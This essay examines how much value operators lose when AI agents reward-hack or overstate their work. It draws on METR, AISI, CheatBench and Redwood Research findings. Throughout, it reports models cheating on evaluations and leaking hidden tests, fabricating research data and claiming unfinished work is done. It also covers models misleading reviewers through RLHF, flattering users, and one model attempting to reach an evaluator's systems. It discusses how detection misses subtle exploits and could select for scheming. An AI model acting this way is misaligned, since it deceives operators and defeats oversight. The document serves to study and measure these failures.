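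This study measures overstatement, and METR doesn't attribute it to reward hacking. Some of the patches may have been exploits, but a model could also write a clumsy patch because nobody told it the project's conventions. To estimate a loss from the overstatement, an operator would need to know how long maintainers spend on reviews and how long they would take to write the patches themselves, and METR asked the maintainers for both.

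Suppose a maintainer needs two hours to write a patch, half of the agent's patches are acceptable, and the rest are useless. Reviewing a patch then saves an hour of writing on average, so it's worthwhile only if the review takes less than an hour. An operator who relied on a grader that passed every patch would expect each review to save two hours, and might let maintainers spend 90 minutes on it. The operator would then lose half an hour per patch compared with having maintainers write everything. If reviews took ten minutes, the operator would still gain 50 minutes per patch, though less than expected.

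### One model, three scores

The maintainers gave a definite verdict on the patches in METR's study, but it's less obvious how to count the result when a model cheats in a test of its abilities. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated.

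| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected cheating by the model more often than by any other public model on the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

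Counting cheating as failure is the right measure of how much work the model would deliver to an operator if it cheated as often on real tasks, since a copied answer doesn't do the job. It may underrate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating is meant to measure ability, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. This is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

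Even 11.3 hours could be too high, because runs in which METR missed the cheating still count as successes.

Counting the cheating as success raises the estimated time horizon more than twentyfold, but the model isn't necessarily worth only a twentieth of what it seems to be. Time horizons are sensitive to changes in success rate because success tends to fall slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's success rate drops by 10 percentage points each time the length of the task doubles. Crediting it with another 20 points of false successes then doubles the task length at which it succeeds half the time twice over, which makes the time horizon four times as long.

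METR's three figures therefore show how much the model's ability was overstated, on a scale that magnifies the overstatement. They don't measure a loss, because nobody was relying on the work and METR didn't compare the model with an alternative. METR also warns that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in a firm's own work could be quite different. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

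*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and models continue to improve quickly at work that a program can check. Longer tasks should make high estimates more reliable, but they don't settle how to count a run in which the model cheated.

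### From more code to more users

An operator could avoid all these difficulties by comparing the final results of work done with and without AI. METR did this in a randomised trial of AI tools from early 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers were 19% less productive with them. METR says the disagreement between graders and maintainers makes this result slightly less surprising, but the trial didn't show how much of the slowdown came from code that only looked right. The tools are also long out of date, and other studies of coding agents have found gains of 35% to 40%.

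Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. They therefore published less than half as many releases per commit.

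People may adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate the tool's apparent effect. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI. Those developers' commits rose by 23% in the long run, far less than the 109% for agents that work alongside the developer.

The shrinking gains might seem to show that much of the new code is worthless. Demirer and colleagues instead explain them by human bottlenecks, since people still have to review, combine and publish the code. They model software as a series of stages, each of which needs both the output of the previous stage and some human effort. If the input to a stage grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, its output grows by a factor

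G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the input from the previous stage, and σ measures how easily extra input can make up for scarce human effort. The paper's best fit to the autocomplete data is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With these values, even unlimited code could raise the output of the next stage by only 59%. The middle column below comes from applying the formula repeatedly, starting with the measured increase in lines of code.

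| Output | Autocomplete, measured increase | Autocomplete, increase from the formula | Agents working alongside the developer, measured increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | (starting point) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Requests to merge changes | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

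The formula has no term for bad code or exploits, yet it gives roughly the right pattern. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reward hacking or even show that any took place, though it doesn't rule it out either. Code that passes its tests but needs long, careful review would use up the same scarce human effort and produce much the same figures. A formula with two adjustable numbers can also fit five data points without being the right explanation.

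*AI boosts worker productivity*, by Eastwood, reports that Demirer advises managers to move people and money towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. This would help a firm with too few reviewers whether or not the code was sound. But if the agents were writing unsound code, some of the extra reviewers would be doing work that better scoring of the agents could have avoided.

More releases did not bring more use. About 100,000 new iPhone and iPad apps came out in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents became common. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Total downloads were flat for new Android apps and fell for new Chrome extensions.

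Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps are mostly failing to reach users. But more apps may be finding a small audience, even though a larger share found none and total use stayed flat. If 86% of the 100,000 apps from April 2026 also fell short of ten ratings, about 14,000 would reach that mark, compared with between 6,300 and 10,500 per month in the earlier period.

These results show more releases with AI than without it, but no clear change in total use. The commit count overstates the gain. The researchers can't tell whether the new apps are poor or users haven't found them yet, because ratings and downloads are their only evidence of quality. Their app-store data also omit software that companies write for their own use, such as the firm's database.

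## How much is lost when the work is hard to check?

Software at least comes with tests, even if they miss things. There may be no program that can check a research report or a strategy memo, and an expert reading it quickly may not be able to tell good work from work that only looks good. Operators usually score such work by whether someone approves of it.

### How approval replaces correctness

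Suppose a share c of a model's answers are correct. A reviewer approves correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The approval rate is then

A = c × t + (1 − c) × f.

Training can raise A by making more answers correct, which adds t − f for each unit increase in c, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which adds 1 − c for each unit increase in f.

A reviewer who can verify answers might approve 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. If the model gets 10 percentage points more of its answers right, overall approval rises by 9 points. A reviewer who can't verify answers might approve 80% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so the same improvement raises approval by only 2 points. If half the answers are wrong, and the model makes them persuasive enough that this reviewer approves 70% of them instead of 60%, approval rises by 5 points.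 The model then gets more than twice as much reward for the 10-point gain in persuasion as for the 10-point gain in correctness. The first reviewer is safer because a persuasive argument hardly affects the result of a real check, so few wrong answers pass.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They rewarded it using a model of human judgements, and tried two versions of that reward model. They trained another 7-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

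The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. To determine which outputs were correct, the researchers used readers with no time limit for the answers and full test suites for the programs.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Reviewers' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
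|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the student reviewers did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. But those programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and had a mistake that was easier to find.

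An operator can lose money this way even if the model's work gets no worse. Suppose half of 100 programs are sound, both before and after training, and reviewers approve 80% of the sound ones. Each sound program in use is worth $100, and each faulty one costs $100. If reviewers approve faulty programs at the rates Wen and colleagues found, the operator gets $2,520 from the original model's approved programs and $1,605 from the trained model's. The $915 loss, or 36%, comes entirely from reviewers approving more faulty programs.

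When the researchers trained on correctness itself, the models misled people far less often and improved at the task, which suggests that the flawed reward had caused the problem. The models are several generations old, though, and reviewers given more than a few minutes might have caught more errors. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but operators can't use its error rates to estimate how often a current model would mislead a careful expert.

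In April 2025, OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's account, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the model, although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how much value users lost, and the exploit was not very subtle, since the public noticed it within days.

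### Unfinished work that looks finished

The failures that Ryan Greenblatt describes in the Redwood Research post took more effort to find. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that its operations could run asynchronously and a user could interrupt them. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model did not add a way to interrupt operations, and it did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

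Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 quite consistently left large, loosely specified tasks unfinished and reported them as done. When a task had difficult constraints, the models often relaxed them, sometimes without mentioning it, and usually in a way that made the result obviously worthless. They also played down problems. One model ran a script to set up new machines and told him the job was done, despite getting errors that showed the script had failed. Another wrote multi-step questions that gave away an intermediate answer, then showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw.

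In many of these cases, the model admitted the problem as soon as he asked. A question such as "do you notice any issues?" was enough to expose the flaw in the dataset. So part of the loss came from information that the model had, or could easily have found, and did not volunteer. (The same was true of the cheating approach that he wasted time merging.)

This is one expert's experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. His use was unusual in that he often gave very hard tasks to groups of agents that ran for long periods without supervision. He expects these problems to be much rarer in ordinary software work with a person closely involved. He doesn't report how many tasks he gave the models, so we can't calculate a failure rate.

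Greenblatt is also unsure how much of this is misalignment, because in many of his examples the model may have been trying to appear successful or may just not have been good enough at the work. A model that relaxes a constraint, for example, may not have understood why it mattered. He thinks the case for misalignment is clearer when an agent cheats and then doesn't mention it. He tentatively attributes the behavior to training that rewarded models for hard-to-check work that graders mistook for good work.

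Developers' own tests also suggest that he isn't just unlucky. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. But an honest agent can't succeed at an impossible task, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

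### Can reviewers and better prompts repair this?

If a model admits its failures when someone asks, a second model could ask every time. Greenblatt tried this. He also gave agents a checklist to complete before stopping, had separate agents review the work against his instructions, and used a planning agent to assign whatever was missing. He estimates that measures tailored to the specific issue resolved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one.

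Suppose each problem ruins 20 of 100 reports, with no overlap, and a sound report is worth $100. The measures would reduce the number of ruined reports from 40 to 14 and raise the value of the batch from $6,000 to $8,600, before the cost of the measures themselves. If a perfect check cost $40 a report, as in the earlier example, checking every report would then be worthwhile only if using a bad one cost more than about $286, up from $100 without the measures.

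The two percentages are rough personal estimates, and they can only cover the failures Greenblatt noticed. The measures also slowed the work and made the output more bloated, and he thought a very thorough checklist did more harm than good with Opus 4.6. They relied on his judgement about what was going wrong, so an operator without his experience might have achieved less.

The reviewers had weaknesses of their own:

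- Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to less critical reviews.
- Write-ups sometimes persuaded reviewers that an agent had accomplished something it had not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating.
- Runs that cheated tended to achieve less but look better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to progress.
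- Reviewers seemed to judge a project less well if the project was already using periodic reviews to decide what to do next.

We would expect the last weakness when a project optimises for one reviewer's approval. Adding a second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same problems.

### Research agents without a fixed score

Academic research is a useful test because a paper can look complete when its central result is wrong. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, collected 201 open-ended machine-learning research tasks and had Claude Code, a coding agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results based on invented or placeholder data. It often did this after its code had failed to run, and it still did so when the instructions forbade fabrication.

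Another audit examined complete papers written by two automated research systems. AI judges flagged possible fabrications, and human annotators verified them. Each system faked experimental results on more than half of the ten tasks and, also on more than half, described methods it had not implemented.

The papers looked much better than they were. Across three models, average scores out of 10 were between 7.4 and 7.75 for clarity, but between 3.35 and 4.05 for soundness. The AI judges could inspect the code and found more fabrications than the human reviewers, who mainly read the papers. Someone who reads only the paper would therefore miss some of them. Each paper cost less than three dollars to produce, but an operator could lose far more by acting on an invented result.

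Even judges with access to the code disagreed about which system was better. A Gemini model gave one system an average overall score of 5.0 and the other 2.2, while a Claude model gave them 3.5 and 5.7. An operator's choice between the systems would therefore have depended on which judge they used. *MLR-Bench* reports that its AI judges differed from human reviewers no more than the human reviewers differed from each other. But it bases this on finding no statistically significant difference in a study with ten reviewers, which could easily have missed a real difference.

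These agents date from early 2025. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tabular data has changed from the data a model normally handles. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to computing hardware to produce a publishable paper. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

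The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers thought their initial ideas were reasonable. But the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five hours. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they failed, argued that no such detector could exist.

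The researchers found no significant reward hacking in the sense of hidden or misrepresented results. Five subagents invented or misreported something, but the main agent had been told to check their work and caught all five. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Some of the paper's collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, because it was an easy way to finish a paper. The lead researchers defined reward hacking more narrowly, as using deception to get a high score for the paper.

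Most of this shortfall was visible to the operator. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, and its usual rating was "Weak Reject". This was higher than the experts' scores, and one outside AI reviewer rated the work higher still, but an operator who read the reviews would not have expected a publishable paper. The operator lost most of the value of a paper, compared with what the authors had produced themselves, but the overstatement was fairly small. In *MLR-Bench*, by contrast, the papers presented invented results as real.

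The study covers only two questions. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team says that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the design. Still, reviewer bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the scores were low. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures.

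### Research agents with a fixed score

The same model did far better when researchers gave it something to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them and saw the resulting scores on three to five benchmarks.

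The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on those benchmarks, each measured as a share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it made no progress on one benchmark, its score would be zero however well it did on the others. This makes it harder to raise the score by sacrificing one measured quality for another.

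For each of the ten failures, the highest-scoring method was the best of roughly 150, so the winner's curse probably inflated its original score. It still beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark in all ten cases. Selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all comparisons using longer simulated conversations, which weren't used to select them.

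The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate a benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Any cheating the monitor missed is still in the results.

The agents reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. The researchers rejected a method only if it clearly lowered performance on one of three tests of general ability, so they could have missed damage to other qualities. Chen and colleagues did the work at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, using Anthropic's own model, but they have published the code and benchmarks.

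### How much do measurable goals explain?

Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the model's general ability can't explain the difference in results. But the studies also differed in ways other than how measurable the goal was.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open question in a publishable paper | Improve a small model's benchmark scores |
| Who chose how to measure progress | Mostly the agent | The researchers, in advance |
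| Attempts | One paper per question, revised repeatedly | About 150 scored methods per failure |
| Standard of success | Acceptance by an expert in the question | Better than an untrained model |

The difference in standards alone could explain much of the gap between the two studies' results. Both expert reviewers in the first study found minor results that interested them, so the agents' work had some value. In the second study, nobody asked whether an expert would accept each winning method as an original contribution.

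The human comparison that Chen and colleagues ran is better evidence that feedback matters. They paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours but could not see a score and revise the idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, and for three of them, no human idea scored above zero without also failing the ability tests. The researchers presumably had good judgement about research but still did badly with only one attempt, so the agents' advantage probably owed a lot to being able to try a method, see its score and try again.

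But feedback has to help the agent find an improvement. The agents in the first study got plenty of feedback, which correctly identified many of the faults that the experts later raised, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A benchmark score shows whether the latest change helped, while an agent told that its data are unconvincing still has to work out what better data would be.

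Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, divides the common complaint that research agents lack taste into two failures. A system may propose too few novel approaches, or its evaluator may give scores that don't match true quality. Neither failure quite fits the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, whose early ideas were good and whose reviewers were roughly right. Those agents couldn't turn a bad review into a better plan, so improving the evaluator might not have helped them much.

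A measurable goal is also not enough by itself. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise against only one benchmark, the improvements did not generalise. The successful runs depended on people first choosing and validating several benchmarks that measured the failure in different ways, and that work is itself hard to check. An operator who gives an agent a measurable goal has moved some of the risk from the agent's work to the choice of goal.

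A fairer test would give the same agents one of the ten failures but hide every score until they had submitted a single method. Comparing that method with the best one from the scored runs would show how much the measurable goal helped.

### Does safety research lose more than capabilities research?

Greenblatt and Bowkis et al. both argue that these losses will fall more heavily on AI safety research than on research that makes AI more capable. They reason that capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure it on a benchmark and adjust. Safety researchers often can't measure what they care about, because they can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply.

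The percentages in this example are all invented. Suppose reward hacking destroys 10% of the value of easy-to-check work and 60% of the value of hard-to-check work, and hard-to-check tasks make up 20% of capabilities research and 50% of safety research. The table shows the value lost in each field, and what would happen if developers reduced one kind of loss.

| Situation | Loss in capabilities research | Loss in safety research |
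|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 35% |
| Developers eliminate the loss on easy-to-check work | 12% | 30% |
| Developers halve the loss on hard-to-check work instead | 14% | 20% |

Fixing only the easy-to-check work helps both fields but leaves safety research further behind, which is roughly what Greenblatt fears. He thinks current models probably put safety research at only a modest additional disadvantage, but that the difference will grow as companies fix the problems that hurt them commercially. It might not grow if developers found a way to make models apply the care they learn on checkable tasks to all their work, though Greenblatt doubts this would help much against a model that was deliberately deceiving its developers.

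Nobody has measured the shares in this example, and the available experiments don't show a difference between the two fields. Kirgis and colleagues' question about personas, which came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was closer to safety research than their question about tabular data. It scored slightly better, but two papers are far too few for a comparison. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that we don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. If choosing research directions matters a great deal to capabilities, then capabilities research would have the same weakness.

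Chen and colleagues show that some safety research is easy enough to check that agents can do it well. They chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks existed, and they contrast them with problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. The argument concerns the problems they left out, so their success is compatible with it, but their success does rule out the stronger claim that automated agents can't do useful safety research at all.

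Bowkis and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't depend on how common hard-to-check tasks are. In most fields, later experiments or failures in use eventually expose a mistake. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model, and the harm might come before anyone found the mistake. An unnoticed exploit could therefore do far more harm in safety research than in most other fields, even if reward hacking were equally common in both.

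Several reassuring results may share one flaw, especially if copies of the same model produced them all. Suppose a developer gives a model five safety tests, and an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all five is 0.03%. Now suppose that a quarter of that 20% comes from a flaw common to all the tests. An unsafe model then has a 5% chance of passing all five because of that flaw, and its overall chance of passing is more than 150 times the figure for independent tests. An expert could examine each test separately, find its stated error rate accurate, and still approve a badly overconfident assessment.

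This argument applies most strongly to errors that stay hidden until they cause irreversible harm. The flattery in GPT-4o was also an alignment failure that OpenAI's evaluations missed, but people noticed it quickly and OpenAI could withdraw the update. If most failures in deployed models are like that, safety researchers can learn more from their mistakes than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. But Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with future systems that could cause a catastrophe before anyone can withdraw them, and experience with a chatbot is little evidence about those.

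## Does less detected cheating mean a smaller loss?

Three organisations published cheating rates for leading models in the second half of 2026, and a few of the rates are very low. An operator who can't check most of an agent's work might at least choose a model with a low rate, but the operator's loss also depends on how much harm each case does and how many cases the tests miss.

### Three tests of cheating

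The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and reported the results in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of letters and numbers by breaking into a simulated system. Hacking is part of the task, but only within a stated scope. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model goes outside that scope, or breaks an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Another language model read the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some attempts.

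According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, AISI ran five models 475 times each, and all five cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Chance could move each rate by two or three points, so the order of the three OpenAI models is unreliable. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

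*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Center for AI Safety benchmark covering ten kinds of work, plants opportunities to cheat. In one task, an agent must design a protein so that a manager can assess the agent's abilities. A leftover log gives the location of a colleague's designs. Finding the log is allowed, but opening the colleague's file counts as cheating, even if the agent reads only one line and admits it afterwards. After seven of its own designs had failed, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's work, then opened the file in its next step.

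The overall rates in the paper run from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 47.4%. In September, Infobae reported a different range, from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6, and treated GPT-6 Astra as the best performer.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* says the tracker's reward hacking test measures whether a model exploits loopholes to score well without completing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. One hack in a single pass through 25 scenarios would be 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scores, and it still covers only 25 scenarios.

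| | AISI | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Cybersecurity exercises | Ten kinds of work, from mathematics to board games | 25 scenarios |
| What counts as cheating | Going out of scope or breaking an explicit rule | Taking an opportunity that conflicts with an expectation of honest work | Exploiting a loophole without completing the task |
| Lowest rate | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 11.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
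| Highest rate | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) | 77.9% (Grok 4.7) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

### Why related models score so differently

GPT-6 Astra's rate of 47.4% on CheatBench is about sixty times GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on Gray Swan's test. Better behavior by the newer model is probably not the main reason for the gap. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that the two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations.

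A few words in the instructions can make nearly as large a difference. CheatBench usually doesn't state the rule against cheating, just as an interviewer wouldn't. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 47.4% to 2.8%. The same words lowered the rate of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only from 74.9% to 58.9%, and an instruction to do its own work raised it to 79.6%. GPT-6 Astra could therefore rank among the most honest models on a test that states the rule, but would rank in the middle on one that doesn't. Operators also can't count on such reminders in general. *BAITBENCH* cites earlier work by Von Arx and colleagues in which prompts reduced reward hacking only in narrow settings.

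Agents also cheat more when they are asked to do something impossible. One chess test was described to agents as measuring their ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no language model can do by its own play. When Phan and colleagues replaced that with a sentence about playing "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's use of a forbidden chess engine fell from 90% of games to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the change for GPT-6 Astra is too large to be chance.

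The cheating rate also depends on the software around the model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time with Meta's own agent software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. An operator who builds a custom agent around a model can't assume the published rate applies.

An overall rate may also be a poor guide to any one kind of work. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games and 100% of knowledge-work tasks, such as preparing documents for a client. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of mathematical research tasks and in no tasks in five other categories. Mathematics accounts for more than half of its overall rate of 11.2%.

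Some of the cheating CheatBench counts would cause an ordinary operator no loss. For example, one task asks the agent to factor a large number in an interview that forbids code. An operator who only wanted the factors would welcome the use of code. The breach is still informative because an agent that ignores this restriction may ignore others.

Several of the tasks also make honest work fail. In a jigsaw-counting task, the checker rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted wrong one. In the creative writing task, it accepts only a near copy of another candidate's text. As with other impossible tasks, the cheating rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. But Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

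Finally, a published rate depends on how thoroughly the tester looks for cheating. Suppose one model cheats in 10% of runs and its developer detects half of them, while another cheats in 8% and its developer detects nine-tenths. The published rates would be 5% and 7.2%, so the model that cheats less would look worse. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR called it a reassuring sign that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol.

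### Rate times cost

Even a perfectly accurate cheating rate would count searching the internet for an answer the same as more dangerous cheating. In one of AISI's tests, which was impossible to solve because someone had misconfigured it, a model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

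To get from rates to losses, an operator has to separate the kinds of exploit. Let r_k be the share of tasks that contain an exploit of kind k, and c_k the average loss from each case compared with the same model without that exploit, including any harm to later work. Then

average loss per task = r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + … + r_m c_m,

where m is the number of kinds.

Suppose the firm gives its agents 1,000 tasks. In 100 of them the agent cheats blatantly, and the firm's ordinary checks catch it, so each one costs only the $10 needed to run it again. In ten others the agent uses a subtle exploit, and the firm uses the work and loses $1,500 each time. The developer then releases a model with 90% fewer blatant hacks.

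| Kind of exploit | Cost per case | Cases, old model | Cases, new model | Loss, old model | Loss, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | $10 | 100 | 10 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Subtle | $1,500 | 10 | 10 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | | 110 | 20 | $16,000 | $15,100 |

Detected cheating has fallen by 90%, but the loss has fallen by less than 6%. Even a complete count of exploits would fall by 82%, because a $10 case counts the same as a $1,500 one, so better detection wouldn't make the rate a good guide to the loss here. One more subtle exploit in the 1,000 tasks would more than cancel that reduction in loss.

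The result depends on how much each kind of hack costs. If each blatant hack cost $500, perhaps because the agent deleted files that someone had to restore, the same change would reduce the loss from $65,000 to $20,000. In general, the percentage drop in the loss equals the share of the loss caused by the kind of exploit that became rarer, multiplied by the percentage drop in that exploit's frequency. An operator who knows only the cheating rate doesn't know that share, so they can't calculate how much the loss fell.

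AISI expects that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage when they succeed.

### What remains after developers fix what they can see

Blatant hacks will probably disappear first, because developers can only remove behaviour they notice. Each round of fixes therefore leaves behind the exploits that are hardest to notice.

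Suppose a model has 100 different exploits, half of them obvious and half subtle. Each time the developer checks samples of the model's work, it has a 90% chance of finding each obvious exploit and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. It trains away whatever it finds, then checks fresh samples.

| Search | Exploits present | Share that are subtle | Exploits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50% | 50 |
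| Second | 50 | 90% | 9 |
| Third | 41 | 99% | 4.5 |

Between the first search and the third, the number of exploits found falls by 91%, but the number present falls by only 59%. Nearly all of the remaining exploits are subtle. If the developer repeated the first search on the same samples, it would find nothing, even though 50 exploits would remain. All of this can happen without the model hiding anything.

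*Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* gives a small real example from a benchmark for making code run faster. A demanding speed requirement filtered out many hacks, because most were crude tricks that couldn't meet it. Hacks still made up 1–5% of results under this requirement, and penalising them moved OpenAI's o3 from second place to sixth, enough to matter to anyone choosing a model.

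In the post on Redwood Research's blog, Ryan Greenblatt applies the selection argument to whole training processes. Companies prefer a process that produces models that behave better in use. This preference favours models that don't game their training, and equally those that game it but show no visible signs of it in ordinary use. He worries that this could select for scheming, in which a model behaves well for now to gain power later, though he says other kinds of model would fit the same description.

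The argument assumes each exploit has to be found separately. If several exploits come from one general tendency, training against the visible ones could weaken the hidden ones too. Experiments on small models suggest this sometimes happens.

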